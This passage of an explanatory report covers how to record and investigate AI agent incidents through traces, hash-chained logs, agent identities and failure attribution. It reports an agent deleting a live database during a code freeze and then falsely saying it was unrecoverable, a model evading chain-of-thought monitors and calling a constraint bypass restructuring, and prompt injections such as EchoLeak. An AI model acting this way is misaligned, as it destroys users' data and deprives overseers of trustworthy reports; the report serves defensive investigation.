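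The recovery didn't settle which text had affected Grok's answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that xAI also withdrew the public prompt for a time and on 15 July restored one that again allowed politically incorrect answers. The article also describes a better test, in which New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using the system prompts that xAI had published at different dates. With the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, it named the left. Outsiders could have added the appended instructions to such a test once xAI had listed them, but they would still have lacked the code that assembled the bot's input. Grok 3 has not been available through the API since May 2026.

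### Making the configuration recoverable

Willison recommends that xAI's public repository update automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt. This would reveal unpublished changes to the prompt, but not instructions that other code adds later, as happened in July. To catch those, an operator has to save the assembled input, which is the exact text sent to the model for each request after the harness has filled in the template, inserted documents and tool results, and trimmed the history. tianpan.co advises teams that can keep only one version to keep this one rather than the template.

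The operator's copy may still be incomplete. If the developer's server adds its own instructions, only the developer can supply them. Permissions, sampling settings and harness code affect what happens but don't appear in the text, so they need separate records.

Every layer should have a version number and a hash, which is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, even a small change gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash. A version number alone is less reliable, because a colleague can correct a typo in "prompt-v3.1" and republish it without changing the number. The operator stores each text once, under its hash, so the logs need to hold only the hash. The operator can't hash a hosted model,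 so it has to record the exact version name that the provider returns and rely on the provider not to change what the name refers to.

Those identifiers are useful only if the harness attaches them to each action when it happens. If the log records a deletion at 2:14 a.m. and the prompt versions are listed separately, the investigator has to guess which version had reached which server by then. In the invented case, investigators can sort the 412 deletions by configuration if each record includes the hashes of the prompt and settings, the harness version, the flags and the role. If the harness had updated itself during the night, and the new version had made all 32 deletions of accounts with open orders but few of the others, the investigators would examine the update before blaming the model.

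The operator also needs a change history for every layer, recording the old and new values, who made the change, who approved it and when it took effect. The software that deploys changes should write this history. If employees write it, someone who bypasses review, as xAI says happened in May, can also leave the change out of the history.

To make later tampering visible, the operator can chain the entries by computing each hash from the new entry together with the previous hash:

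hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(entry *n* + hash of entry *n* − 1)

Altering an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it. An administrator who controls the whole history could recompute them all, so someone outside that administrator's control should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash.

### Recording what people intended

A complete technical record would establish that the setting was 30, but not whether anyone intended it to be. In the July incident, xAI deliberately told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. By its own account, it also accidentally told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The two instructions are so alike that nobody could tell from the wording which one was deliberate. Calling the old instructions "deprecated" implies that someone had decided to retire them, and a dated record of that decision would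 support the claim.

An earlier Grok incident raised the same issue. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could read it because xAI left the prompt open to users. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, said an employee had added the line "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", believing it would help. xAI removed it after users pointed it out. Outsiders could verify the instruction but not the explanation, because a company that had approved the line and then disowned it could have said the same thing. VentureBeat likewise found it unclear whether the May change was a political stunt, a protest by a disgruntled employee or a failed experiment.

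Investigators can tell an error from a choice using three documents, if all three date from before the incident. The request records what somebody wanted and why. The specification turns the request into exact behaviour, including numbers and exceptions. The approval records who accepted the change, and should include the hash of what that person accepted. If the request and specification differ, someone misunderstood the request or changed it on purpose. If the specification and the setting differ, someone probably entered the setting incorrectly. An approval of the final version shows that a person with authority accepted it, although reviewers sometimes approve things they haven't read closely.

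In the invented case, the change history records which employee entered 30 days. The employee was working from a ticket, a written request in which the manager who wanted the clean-up had asked for 365 days. The investigators find no later request for a different number. The ticket was written before the deletions, so the company didn't choose 365 with hindsight. The 380 deletions therefore came from an error in the specification.

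The ticket and the change history don't show why the employee entered 30. The employee may have mistyped it, copied it from a test system or misunderstood a conversation with the manager. If a reviewer approved the change with the ticket attached, two people missed the discrepancy, and the company has to fix its review process as well as the number.

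## Recording what the agent did

The ticket and the change history explain the 380 deletions, but not the 32 accounts with open orders. For those, the investigators need the trace, the ordered record of one agent run: what went into the model, what it produced, which tools the harness ran and what they returned. The company must decide before an incident what its traces will contain, so it needs to know which causes each kind of record can reveal.

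### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake. Their framework for agents has three categories, including system factors and contextual factors. System factors stay the same from one use of an agent to the next. They are its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and harness. Contextual factors are specific to the task and include how the user defined it, which tools the agent had and what information the agent received.

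Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did with all this. The paper describes four, using a programming agent that has to add the payment service Stripe to a website. The agent might overlook part of the existing code and plan to duplicate it (observation), or fail to realise that subscriptions require recurring bills (understanding). It might build its own form for card details when Stripe supplies a safer one (decision-making), or write the right code but leave out the error handling (action execution). The paper uses "cognitive" for flaws that people can observe in an agent's behaviour, and doesn't assume that agents think as humans do.

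Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but system and contextual factors cause them. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The harness's failure to filter the text is a system factor, and the page is a contextual one. The operator could improve the filter, keep the agent away from such pages, or both.

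The framework doesn't separate misbehaviour from flawed configuration. Its system factors include both training, which is the developer's responsibility, and the system prompt and harness, which are configuration. A cognitive error isn't always misbehaviour, since an agent may misread a vague prompt as a competent person might. Investigators can use the categories to generate hypotheses, but they still need the three comparisons to decide what was at fault.

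### Which records reveal which causes

Ezell and colleagues link each kind of record to the factors it can help identify. These links appear below, with examples from the invented case.

| Record | Factors it can reveal | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | System | Whether the ban on deleting accounts with open orders was present |
| Logs of harness components | System | Whether the harness passed on the order status |
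| System documentation, change logs and artefacts such as harness code | System | Whether an update changed the harness that night |
| User prompts | Contextual | What the employee asked for |
| External information given to the model | Contextual | What the order lookup returned |
| Tool details, including version, functions, access, state and errors | Contextual | Whether the order system had reached a cap on requests |
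| Chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do | All three | How the model interpreted the ban |
| Model responses and actions | All three | Which deletions the model requested |
| Log metadata, such as times and identifiers | All three | Which run and which model each entry belongs to |
| Run settings and access to the model | All three, mainly by allowing a reconstruction | Whether the same input leads to the same deletion |

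The table is too strict if investigators read each row separately. It links user prompts only to contextual factors, but investigators can't establish that an agent misunderstood a request without reading it. A finding of misbehaviour always depends on at least two records, one of what the agent received and one of what it did.

Many of these records are sensitive, so the paper separates what belongs in an incident report from what companies should keep for investigators. A report should give the exact model and system version, settings such as temperature, links to public documentation, and basic facts about each tool, including what it lets the agent do. It can include redacted logs. Developers and operators should keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, along with change logs. For each tool, they should record what the agent attempted, what the tool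 returned, how the agent gained access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after the interaction.

### EchoLeak

The paper applies its framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. An attacker could email hidden instructions to a user, and the model behind Copilot would follow them and reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it.

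Ezell and colleagues could identify a contributing factor of each kind from public information. Copilot's harness detected neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, and the attacker's text was in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is uncertain, because Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for a request from its user or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

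Those possibilities call for different repairs. If the harness presented the email and the user's request in the same form, the model may have been unable to tell them apart, and the harness needs to label them. A model that recognised the commands as malicious and still obeyed them needs retraining, whatever the harness does. Outsiders couldn't tell which had happened, or whether Microsoft's fix had removed the cause or only blocked one way of exploiting it. According to the paper, investigators would need logs of the email, the intermediate prompts and the outputs. They would also need the model's chain of thought, and the documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences and the later fix.

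### A trace entry for one deletion

The invented company is similarly uncertain about the 32 deletions, but it has a good trace. This part of the trace covers one deletion.

| Field | Invented entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 88, steps 538 and 539 | The order of events, even if two computers' clocks disagree |
| Time | 02:14:07 and 02:14:09 | Which entries in other systems' logs concern the same event |
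| Identities | Agent "account-cleaner", started by employee E-27 | Who acted, and on whose behalf |
| Configuration | Hashes of the prompt, settings and harness code | What was in force |
| Model input | Reference to the saved text, which contains the ban | Whether the rule reached the model |
| Model output | A request to look up open orders, then a request to delete | What the model asked for, as distinct from what the harness ran |
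| Tool calls | Order lookup for customer 20881, then deletion of customer 20881 | Whether the agent checked the right customer |
| Tool results | Lookup succeeded and returned an empty list, deletion succeeded | What the agent had to go on |
| Approval | Not requested | Whether a person took part in the decision |
| Effect | Account present before step 539 and absent after it | Whether the action took place |

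The prompt included the ban, and the agent checked for open orders before deleting and received an empty list. On that information the ban didn't apply and there was nothing to approve, so the agent met both the literal standard and the competent-person standard, unless something else in its input mentioned an order. Customer 20881 did have an open order, so the fault lies somewhere between the order system and the model's input, and retraining the model wouldn't correct it. Without a record of the lookup, investigators would have only the prompt and the deletion, and would see a breach of a plain prohibition.

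This entry shows that the agent was not at fault for one deletion. For each of the other 31 accounts, the investigators have to check whether the agent made a lookup, whether the lookup was for the right customer, and what it returned.

The approval and lookup result fields are easy to record badly. If the agent didn't seek approval, the entry should be "not requested", because a blank could also mean that the recorder never captured approvals. The result of a lookup should distinguish an empty list from a failed search. If the order system returns an empty list in both cases, neither the agent nor the investigator can tell that a search failed.

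### OpenTelemetry's common field names

Operators can take many of these fields from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for the data programs record about their own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the temperature, and the seed (a number that makes a repeated request more likely to give the same result). It has separate fields for the model the operator requested and the model that responded, which helps when the operator requests a general name, such as "gpt-4", and a specific version responds.

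Recording the most useful evidence is optional. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* marks the arguments and results of tool calls as "Opt-In", and by default, instructions, inputs and outputs are not recorded. With those settings, the invented trace would show that the agent ran an order lookup and then a deletion, but not which customer they concerned or that the lookup had returned nothing. It wouldn't show an error either, because the lookup itself succeeded. An investigator could easily conclude that the agent had seen the open order and deleted the account anyway.

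OpenTelemetry sets this default because prompts and outputs are often large and sensitive, storing them is expensive, and regulations may restrict who can read them. For live systems where volume or privacy is a concern, it recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it on the span. This suits investigations well, since the company can restrict access to the content without losing it. However, a copy of the conventions from April 2026 lists a common way of recording those references as still to be done.

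The field names keep changing. The software company Greptime (2026) lists changes to the generative AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing recording tools not to switch to the new version by default, so one company's logs may contain both names, and a search for either would miss some entries. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026. They still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August. Operators can use the conventions now, but they should record the version with each trace.

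### Separate identities for agents and people

An audit trail is a record that lets a third party establish who or what did something, when and on whose authority. OpenTelemetry's fields supply only part of that record. As TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out, they identify the software that ran, which is enough for a programmer tracing a fault. An auditor also wants to know who authorised the agent, what limits applied and whether they held.

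If the invented agent had logged in with employee E-27's account, the database would have recorded the employee's name against all 412 deletions. Nobody could have told from that log whether a person or an agent made each one. The same problem could arise in a case like the Kiro outage if an agent acts through an engineer's login.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to give each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They warn against sharing keys among agents because this makes it easier for an attacker to impersonate one. Shared keys also leave investigators unable to tell the agents apart. Operators should keep a registry of trusted agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any that aren't listed. When one agent hands part of its work to another, the agencies want the delegation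 to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom, so that investigators can trace the authority for an action back to a person.

An audit log can correctly identify the agent that acted and still mislead investigators. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a company's procurement agent and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent did carry out those actions. Investigators also need the agent's input to find out who was directing it.

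### Matching the trace against other logs

The harness produced the trace, but the systems the agent acted on keep their own logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check an agent's reports against system logs. They also warn that tools may operate outside what an agent's monitoring covers.

In the invented case, the investigators can start with the database. If its log contains 412 deletions under the agent's identity, and each matches a tool call in the trace, the two records support each other. A tool call with no matching deletion would suggest that the tool had wrongly reported success. A deletion with no matching call would mean the agent had another route to the database, someone else had used its key, or the recorder had missed an event. Matching is most reliable when the harness passes each tool call's identifier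 to the database, which stores it with the deletion. Otherwise the investigators have to match customer numbers and times, and allow for differences between the clocks.

The order system's log can narrow down the cause of the empty list. If the log contains the lookup at 02:14:07 and an answer with one open order, the harness lost the answer on the way to the model. If it shows that the order system returned an empty list, the fault lies in that system or in the query the lookup tool sent. If it doesn't contain the lookup, the request never arrived, and some other component produced the empty list, perhaps after timing out.

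Some facts may not appear in any of these logs. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a web-browsing agent whose log consists of screen snapshots. The snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a website's data policy in an earlier session, so the browser's provider may have to record that separately.

### Detecting altered records

Investigators also need to know whether anyone has changed the trace since the incident. The hash chain described above for change histories works for individual actions too.

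Suppose someone at the invented company wants to blame the agent and changes the result at step 538 from an empty list to one open order. The altered entry no longer matches its stored hash. If that person recomputes that hash and every later one, the final hash will differ from any copy of the original final hash an outsider received earlier.

The protection depends on how often outsiders receive those copies. If the company sends its latest hash to an outside party once an hour, someone with full control of the log can rewrite up to an hour of entries before the next copy goes out. Someone could also cut off the end of the log and leave a shorter chain in which every hash is correct, so the outside copy should include the number of entries.

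A hash chain can reveal that a log entry was altered later, but not that it was false when written or that an action was never recorded. If an agent keeps its own log and falsely writes that a manager approved a deletion, the chain will make later changes to that entry detectable, just as it would for a true one. Investigators had to deal with falsified records in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

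The agent must not be able to alter or stop the recorder. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to isolate agents so that they can't write to logs, and to require a person to review and approve any request to delete logs. The harness is a convenient place for a recorder because everything passes through it, but an agent that can run commands on the same computer may be able to edit the harness or stop the recording. A separate gateway between the agent and its tools is safer if it runs under credentials the agent doesn't have. The gateway will still miss anything the agent does by another route, so investigators also need to check its records against other logs.

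### Why agent logs are hard to read

Even a complete and unaltered trace may be hard to use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context make agent logs very large, and that much of the content is repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight. Logs are also fragmented when several agents share a task. In the agencies' example, separate agents for planning, retrieval and execution approve payments together, and one payment goes wrong. Each agent sees only part of the work, so investigators can't tell from any single log which agent made the mistake or which design choice led to it.

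Much of the repetition comes from the harness resending the whole conversation after every tool call, so a recorder that saves each input in full stores the early text again and again. If each of *n* calls adds *k* words, the saved inputs contain *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 words of accumulated results. In the invented case, two calls for each of the 412 deletions make 824 calls. If each added 100 words, the recorder would save about 34 million words, of which only 82,400 were new. The total would be smaller if the harness condensed the conversation as it went. As with stored prompts, a better recorder saves each piece of text once and lists the hashes of the pieces that made up each input, so that investigators can rebuild any input exactly.

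The agencies advise developers to make comprehensive logging the default and to keep one unified audit log of the exchanges among agents. They want tool use and its results recorded in a form people can read, and they want operators to log changes to identities and privileges, which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. Operators should combine human review with automated analysis. The agencies also recommend storage-efficient methods that don't lose "critical information", but they leave each organisation to decide what is critical. Tool arguments and results should be among the last records an operator discards, because without them it is easy to misread the cause of the 32 deletions.

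### Storage, privacy and retention

Privacy is a harder problem than storage because the details that explain an action are often personal. The invented trace contains customer numbers, login dates and orders, and a support agent's trace would contain whatever customers had written to the agent. Ezell and colleagues note that privacy requirements and confidentiality agreements can prevent companies from keeping some logs or sharing them with outside investigators. They also say that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting incidents fully.

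To reduce the risk without destroying the evidence, an operator can replace each customer's name with a code that stays the same throughout the logs, so that investigators can still match a lookup to a deletion. It can also keep personal content outside the hash chain and put only a hash of that content in the chain, so that it can erase a customer's data without breaking the chain. Someone could guess short content, such as a telephone number, and check the guess against the hash, so the operator should add a long random value to the content before hashing it, and erase that value together with the content.

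Logs can still be deleted before anyone investigates. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025 Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Customers who rarely log in, such as those in the invented case, may take much longer than 30 days to notice that their accounts are gone. The paper recommends a default period that companies can extend when an incident needs investigation. Companies could also keep logs longer from the start where incidents are more likely or could be more serious, for instance when an agent can make purchases or helps people with financial decisions. An extension can't recover logs that have already expired, so as soon as operators detect an incident, they should ask every company that holds relevant logs to preserve them.

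OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers zero-retention contracts, under which the developer stores no inputs or outputs unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible in such cases, and suggest strict eligibility rules. The operator may still be able to save what its own harness sends and receives, but that record would lack any instructions that the developer's server added and any chain of thought that the developer didn't pass on. An operator that chose zero retention to protect its customers may well have avoided keeping its own copy too, in which case neither party has the trace.

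### The European Union's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require systems classed as high-risk to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the blog post *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026). The logs must cover events that point to a risk or a modification of the system, data for monitoring the system once it is on the market, and the monitoring of its operation. Article 19 requires providers, roughly the developers of a system, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use it.

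These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them along with the other main obligations for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, they will apply from 2 August 2028 (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*). The Omnibus itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late.

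Even once they apply, the duties may not secure the evidence needed to investigate an incident's cause. Article 12 mostly defines the purposes that logs must serve and leaves the choice of fields open, so a provider could argue that a log without tool results complies. Keeping logs for six months is enough for an incident noticed the next morning, but perhaps not for one discovered when a customer returns after a year. The invented agent would probably fall outside the duties, because clearing out dormant customer accounts isn't one of the listed uses. Its operator would then keep a trace only by choice, or because a contract or another law required it.

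## Reading the record and the agent's own reasoning

The trace entry for customer 20881 is easy to interpret because it covers only two steps. The whole run has 824 tool calls, and in other incidents investigators may not know which part of the record to read first. Besides the actions, they may have the text the model wrote while working. They can also ask the agent to explain itself, which is the easiest of these kinds of evidence to obtain and the least reliable.

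### Finding the decisive step

A long failed run usually contains several mistakes, and some of them do no harm. Investigators want the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it formally. Let Z(τ) equal 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake that an agent made at step *t* and replace it with a correct action. Everything before step *t* stays the same, and the later steps change as the correction requires. If the corrected run is τ′, the mistake is decisive when

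Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause. Suppose that, for another of the invented company's 32 accounts, the agent looked up the wrong customer, received an empty list and then deleted the account. Stopping the deletion would have saved the account, but so would looking up the right customer. The lookup came first, so it is the decisive step.

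Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When to test whether a language model could find this step automatically. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents take turns on a shared task, such as answering a question by searching the web. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, and their runs have at most ten steps. Researchers designed the other, Magentic-One, by hand, and its runs have up to 130 steps. Three experts recorded the responsible agent, the decisive step and a reason for each failure. They spent about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. They settled the doubtful ones by discussion, so the reference answers depend partly on judgment.

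The researchers tried three methods, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step was best for identifying the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On Magentic-One's longer runs, the best score for the exact step was 8.8%, compared with 4.2% for random guessing. In runs of 93 steps or more, all three methods fell to nearly zero.

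The methods were more useful for less exact questions. When any answer within five steps of the right one counted as correct, reading the whole log succeeded in 43.1% of Magentic-One's failures. All three methods also correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures overall. A company with hundreds of failed runs could learn which component to examine first, even if it couldn't trust the diagnosis of any single run.

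### What had changed by 2026

Scores on newer tests are much higher. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, gave three models 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. Each run had 30 steps, one of which contained a deliberately planted error. GPT-4.1 identified the exact step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. On a separate set of 55 agent failures without planted errors, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty turn in 54.5%. The second result is more relevant to incident investigators, although 55 failures is a small sample.

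Part of the rise from 14% to more than half comes from the change of test. On all 184 failures in Who&When, *DeFA* (2026) reports that the step-by-step method identifies the exact step in 22.3 to 27.2% of cases and comes within three steps in about 60%. Even this comparison overstates the improvement, because the 2025 average gave Magentic-One's long runs as much weight as the more numerous short ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) still describes models as performing poorly on this task, and examines whether they contain information about the error that doesn't appear in their answers.

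High scores can also be misleading. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that read each step in isolation, so it couldn't notice that one step contradicted another. It still found the error in all 311 runs of the text-game agent, because deliberately causing an error had left traces in the wording. On the 55 natural failures, a similar classifier was right only 20% of the time. In almost all of these 311 runs, the agent's reasoning also stopped after the faulty step. Models trained on these answers scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning after the error. General-purpose models without this training lost at most 9 points, so they weren't relying on the same shortcut.

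Incidents with several causes are harder still. In another of Xu and Gao's tests, GPT-4.1 had to name every faulty agent in a conversation and no others, and it succeeded in 20.7% of cases. On a measure that gives partial credit, it scored 50.0%, but blaming every agent scored 49.2%.

An operator choosing an attribution tool should therefore ask how it performed on natural failures in runs as long as the operator's own. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing any such tool with rules that ignore the record, such as always naming the last step. Xu and Gao didn't test the strongest models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better. But a tool that is right slightly more than half the time can only suggest where to look. *StepFinder* (2026) also measures how often the correct step appears in a short list of candidates, which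 is closer to what an investigator needs.

In the invented case, the investigators can avoid most of the difficulty by dividing the trace. Each deletion depends on its own lookup, so a short program can compare the two for every account, leaving people only the unusual cases to read.

### Why the right step may not reveal the cause

Correctly identifying which agent failed, and at which step, can still lead to the wrong repair. In Zhang and colleagues' definition, only an agent can make a mistake, and everything else is part of the environment. For customer 20881, an attribution tool would probably identify the deletion at step 539, because stopping it would have saved the account. But the fault was in the empty list that the agent had received. A developer who saw only the tool's result might try to retrain a model that had acted sensibly.

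The experts who labelled Who&When faced the same problem. When an agent failed to find something on the web, they visited the websites to check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The label records only their conclusion, so the written reason that accompanies it is often more useful.

Calling a step a mistake also requires a standard of conduct, which the formula doesn't include. The hypothetical agent could have prevented the 380 deletions by questioning the 30-day limit, but not questioning it was a mistake only if a competent person would have done so. After locating the step, investigators still have to compare the action with the configuration in force. They can also repeat the run with correct information to see whether the agent would have acted properly.

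### What the chain of thought can show

The model's chain of thought can help with that comparison because it may show how the agent interpreted its input. In Xu and Gao's tests on the text-game agent, removing the chain of thought lowered the three models' accuracy by 42 to 46 percentage points, to 15% or less. Much of the evidence about the error was therefore in the reasoning, at least for these artificial errors.

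For each of the 32 deletions, the model's written reasoning could have pointed to a different cause. It might have reasoned that an order is "open" only until the customer pays, which would mean it had misread its instruction. The investigators would then ask whether the prompt defined "open" and whether a competent person could have read it that way. Or the model might have written that the customer had no open orders because the lookup had returned nothing. That would be a false belief it got from its environment, and the investigators would check the order system next.

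The model might also have written that the customer had an open order and that the ban applied, but that the job had to be finished by morning. This would be strong evidence of misbehaviour, since the model would have identified the rule and requested the deletion anyway. The database would record the same deletion in all three cases, and without the reasoning, the trace might not show whether the model misread the rule or disregarded it.

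### Whether the reasoning reflects what drove the action

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually led to the output. They often test this by adding a hint to a question, checking whether the hint affects the model's answer, and then looking for any mention of it in the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logical puzzles to the model DeepSeek-R1, with hints that were either helpful or harmful. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. So if a chain of thought doesn't mention an influence, an investigator can't conclude that the influence was absent.

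Lanham and colleagues instead altered the reasoning itself, by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, and observed the effect on Claude models' answers. If a model gives the same answer after losing half of its reasoning, the missing half probably had little effect on that answer. In a further experiment, three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than models without that training, though the experiment used only one kind of hint. Faithfulness therefore varies with the model and the task. It also varies with the method of measurement, as the title of *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) indicates, so investigators shouldn't apply a percentage from one experiment to an incident involving a different model.

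The most detailed recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of the company's new flagship model. In these tests, Astra performed a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. The monitor had access to only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final outputs, or everything Astra had produced. In some tests, the researchers made one change to the task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor had to determine whether it had influenced Astra's answer.

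Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs, which is a good reason to preserve the reasoning. But Astra's reasoning was less informative than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra writing less. Astra's reasoning often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and it was empty or nearly empty more often than Sol's.

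In two groups of tests, one of them on destructive actions, Astra's reasoning remained less informative even when it was long. The researchers' change shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on grounds that seemed independent of the change. An investigator who found such a sensible justification for a deletion could easily stop looking for what had actually influenced Astra. In some programming tasks, Astra also described a workaround as ordinary code restructuring, whereas Sol more openly called it bypassing a constraint. OpenAI notes that this isn't necessarily deliberate concealment.

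OpenAI also tested how well its models could control their reasoning on request. Each task combined a question with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In one example, the researchers told Astra to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly, so it could evidently answer a question that easy without writing down how it reached the answer.

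When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) listed the decline in monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. It stated that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and could sometimes evade monitors when researchers instructed it to. A year earlier, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers had helped write a paper that described chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee agents.

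OpenAI noted that the findings came largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, and that in other tests it was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also saw no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside ordinary, unrelated text. If a harmful act required a lot of reasoning, some of it would probably still be visible, but deleting a customer account requires very little.

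An incriminating chain of thought is stronger evidence than an innocent one, but investigators can misread both. Some of Sol's reasoning looked suspicious to the monitor because it included shortcuts that Sol had tried and then reversed. In tests of whether Astra got confirmation before acting, Astra sometimes appeared to fail because it was relying on a user's later approval, which a monitor that read only the reasoning couldn't see. Investigators should read each passage alongside the trace to check whether the agent carried out the plan and what permission it had at that point.

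Many operators can't read the agent's full reasoning because the developer gives them only a summary of it, or nothing. A summary may leave out the sentence that shows whether the agent misread a rule or disregarded it. It can also make hesitant or confused reasoning seem more orderly than it was. An operator that has only a summary should record that it is a summary, and ask the developer to preserve the full text if it still exists.

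### What Replit's agent said about itself

When the agent's reasoning is missing from the record, an investigator may want to ask the agent for its reasons. Jason Lemkin did this in July 2025 after an agent deleted his company's data. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when Lemkin had told it not to make changes.

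Lemkin posted screenshots of the agent's replies. Fortune (2025) and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quote or summarise many of them, and several can be assessed against other evidence.

| What the agent said | What other evidence indicates |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the live database | Correct: Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it |
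| Nobody could restore the data, because it had destroyed every version | Wrong: Lemkin reported on 19 July that a rollback had worked |
| It had destroyed months of work | Doubtful: Lemkin had been building with Replit for little more than a week, though some of the data may have been older |
| It had violated explicit instructions | Lemkin agrees, but the public hasn't seen the agent's input at the moment of the deletion |
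| It had panicked when database queries returned nothing | The trace could confirm the empty results, but not the panic |

The agent's false statement about recovery could have led SaaStr to lose its data. Lemkin believed it at first, and told Fortune that he now knew to challenge such answers. Replit's own documentation contradicted the agent. The Stack quotes a guide to the service explaining that a rollback also reversed database changes. Analytics India Magazine, however, treated the agent's mistaken answer as a technical record, reporting that the deletion could not be undone and that the AI's "own logs" confirmed this.

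SaaStr's account calls the statement deception, but it also gives a plainer explanation, that the agent couldn't read Replit's documentation on backups. Masad said much the same, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. This configuration flaw could explain why the agent didn't know about the rollback, but not why it claimed to have destroyed every version, since a competent person without the documentation would have said they didn't know.

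Investigators checking the agent's claim today have to use the 2025 documentation. Replit now explains that a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default, and that restoring a live database requires a separate procedure. Someone who read only the current page might conclude that the agent was nearly right.

### Why an explanation on request is weak evidence

A model answers a question about its past conduct like any other, from the text the harness sends it. That text lists what the agent did, but it includes the reasons only if the harness kept the earlier chain of thought. Otherwise the model has to construct a plausible reason from the actions, as an outsider would. "Panicked" is a natural word for a person who sees an empty database and acts rashly, so a model trained on human writing could use it whether or not anything comparable had happened.

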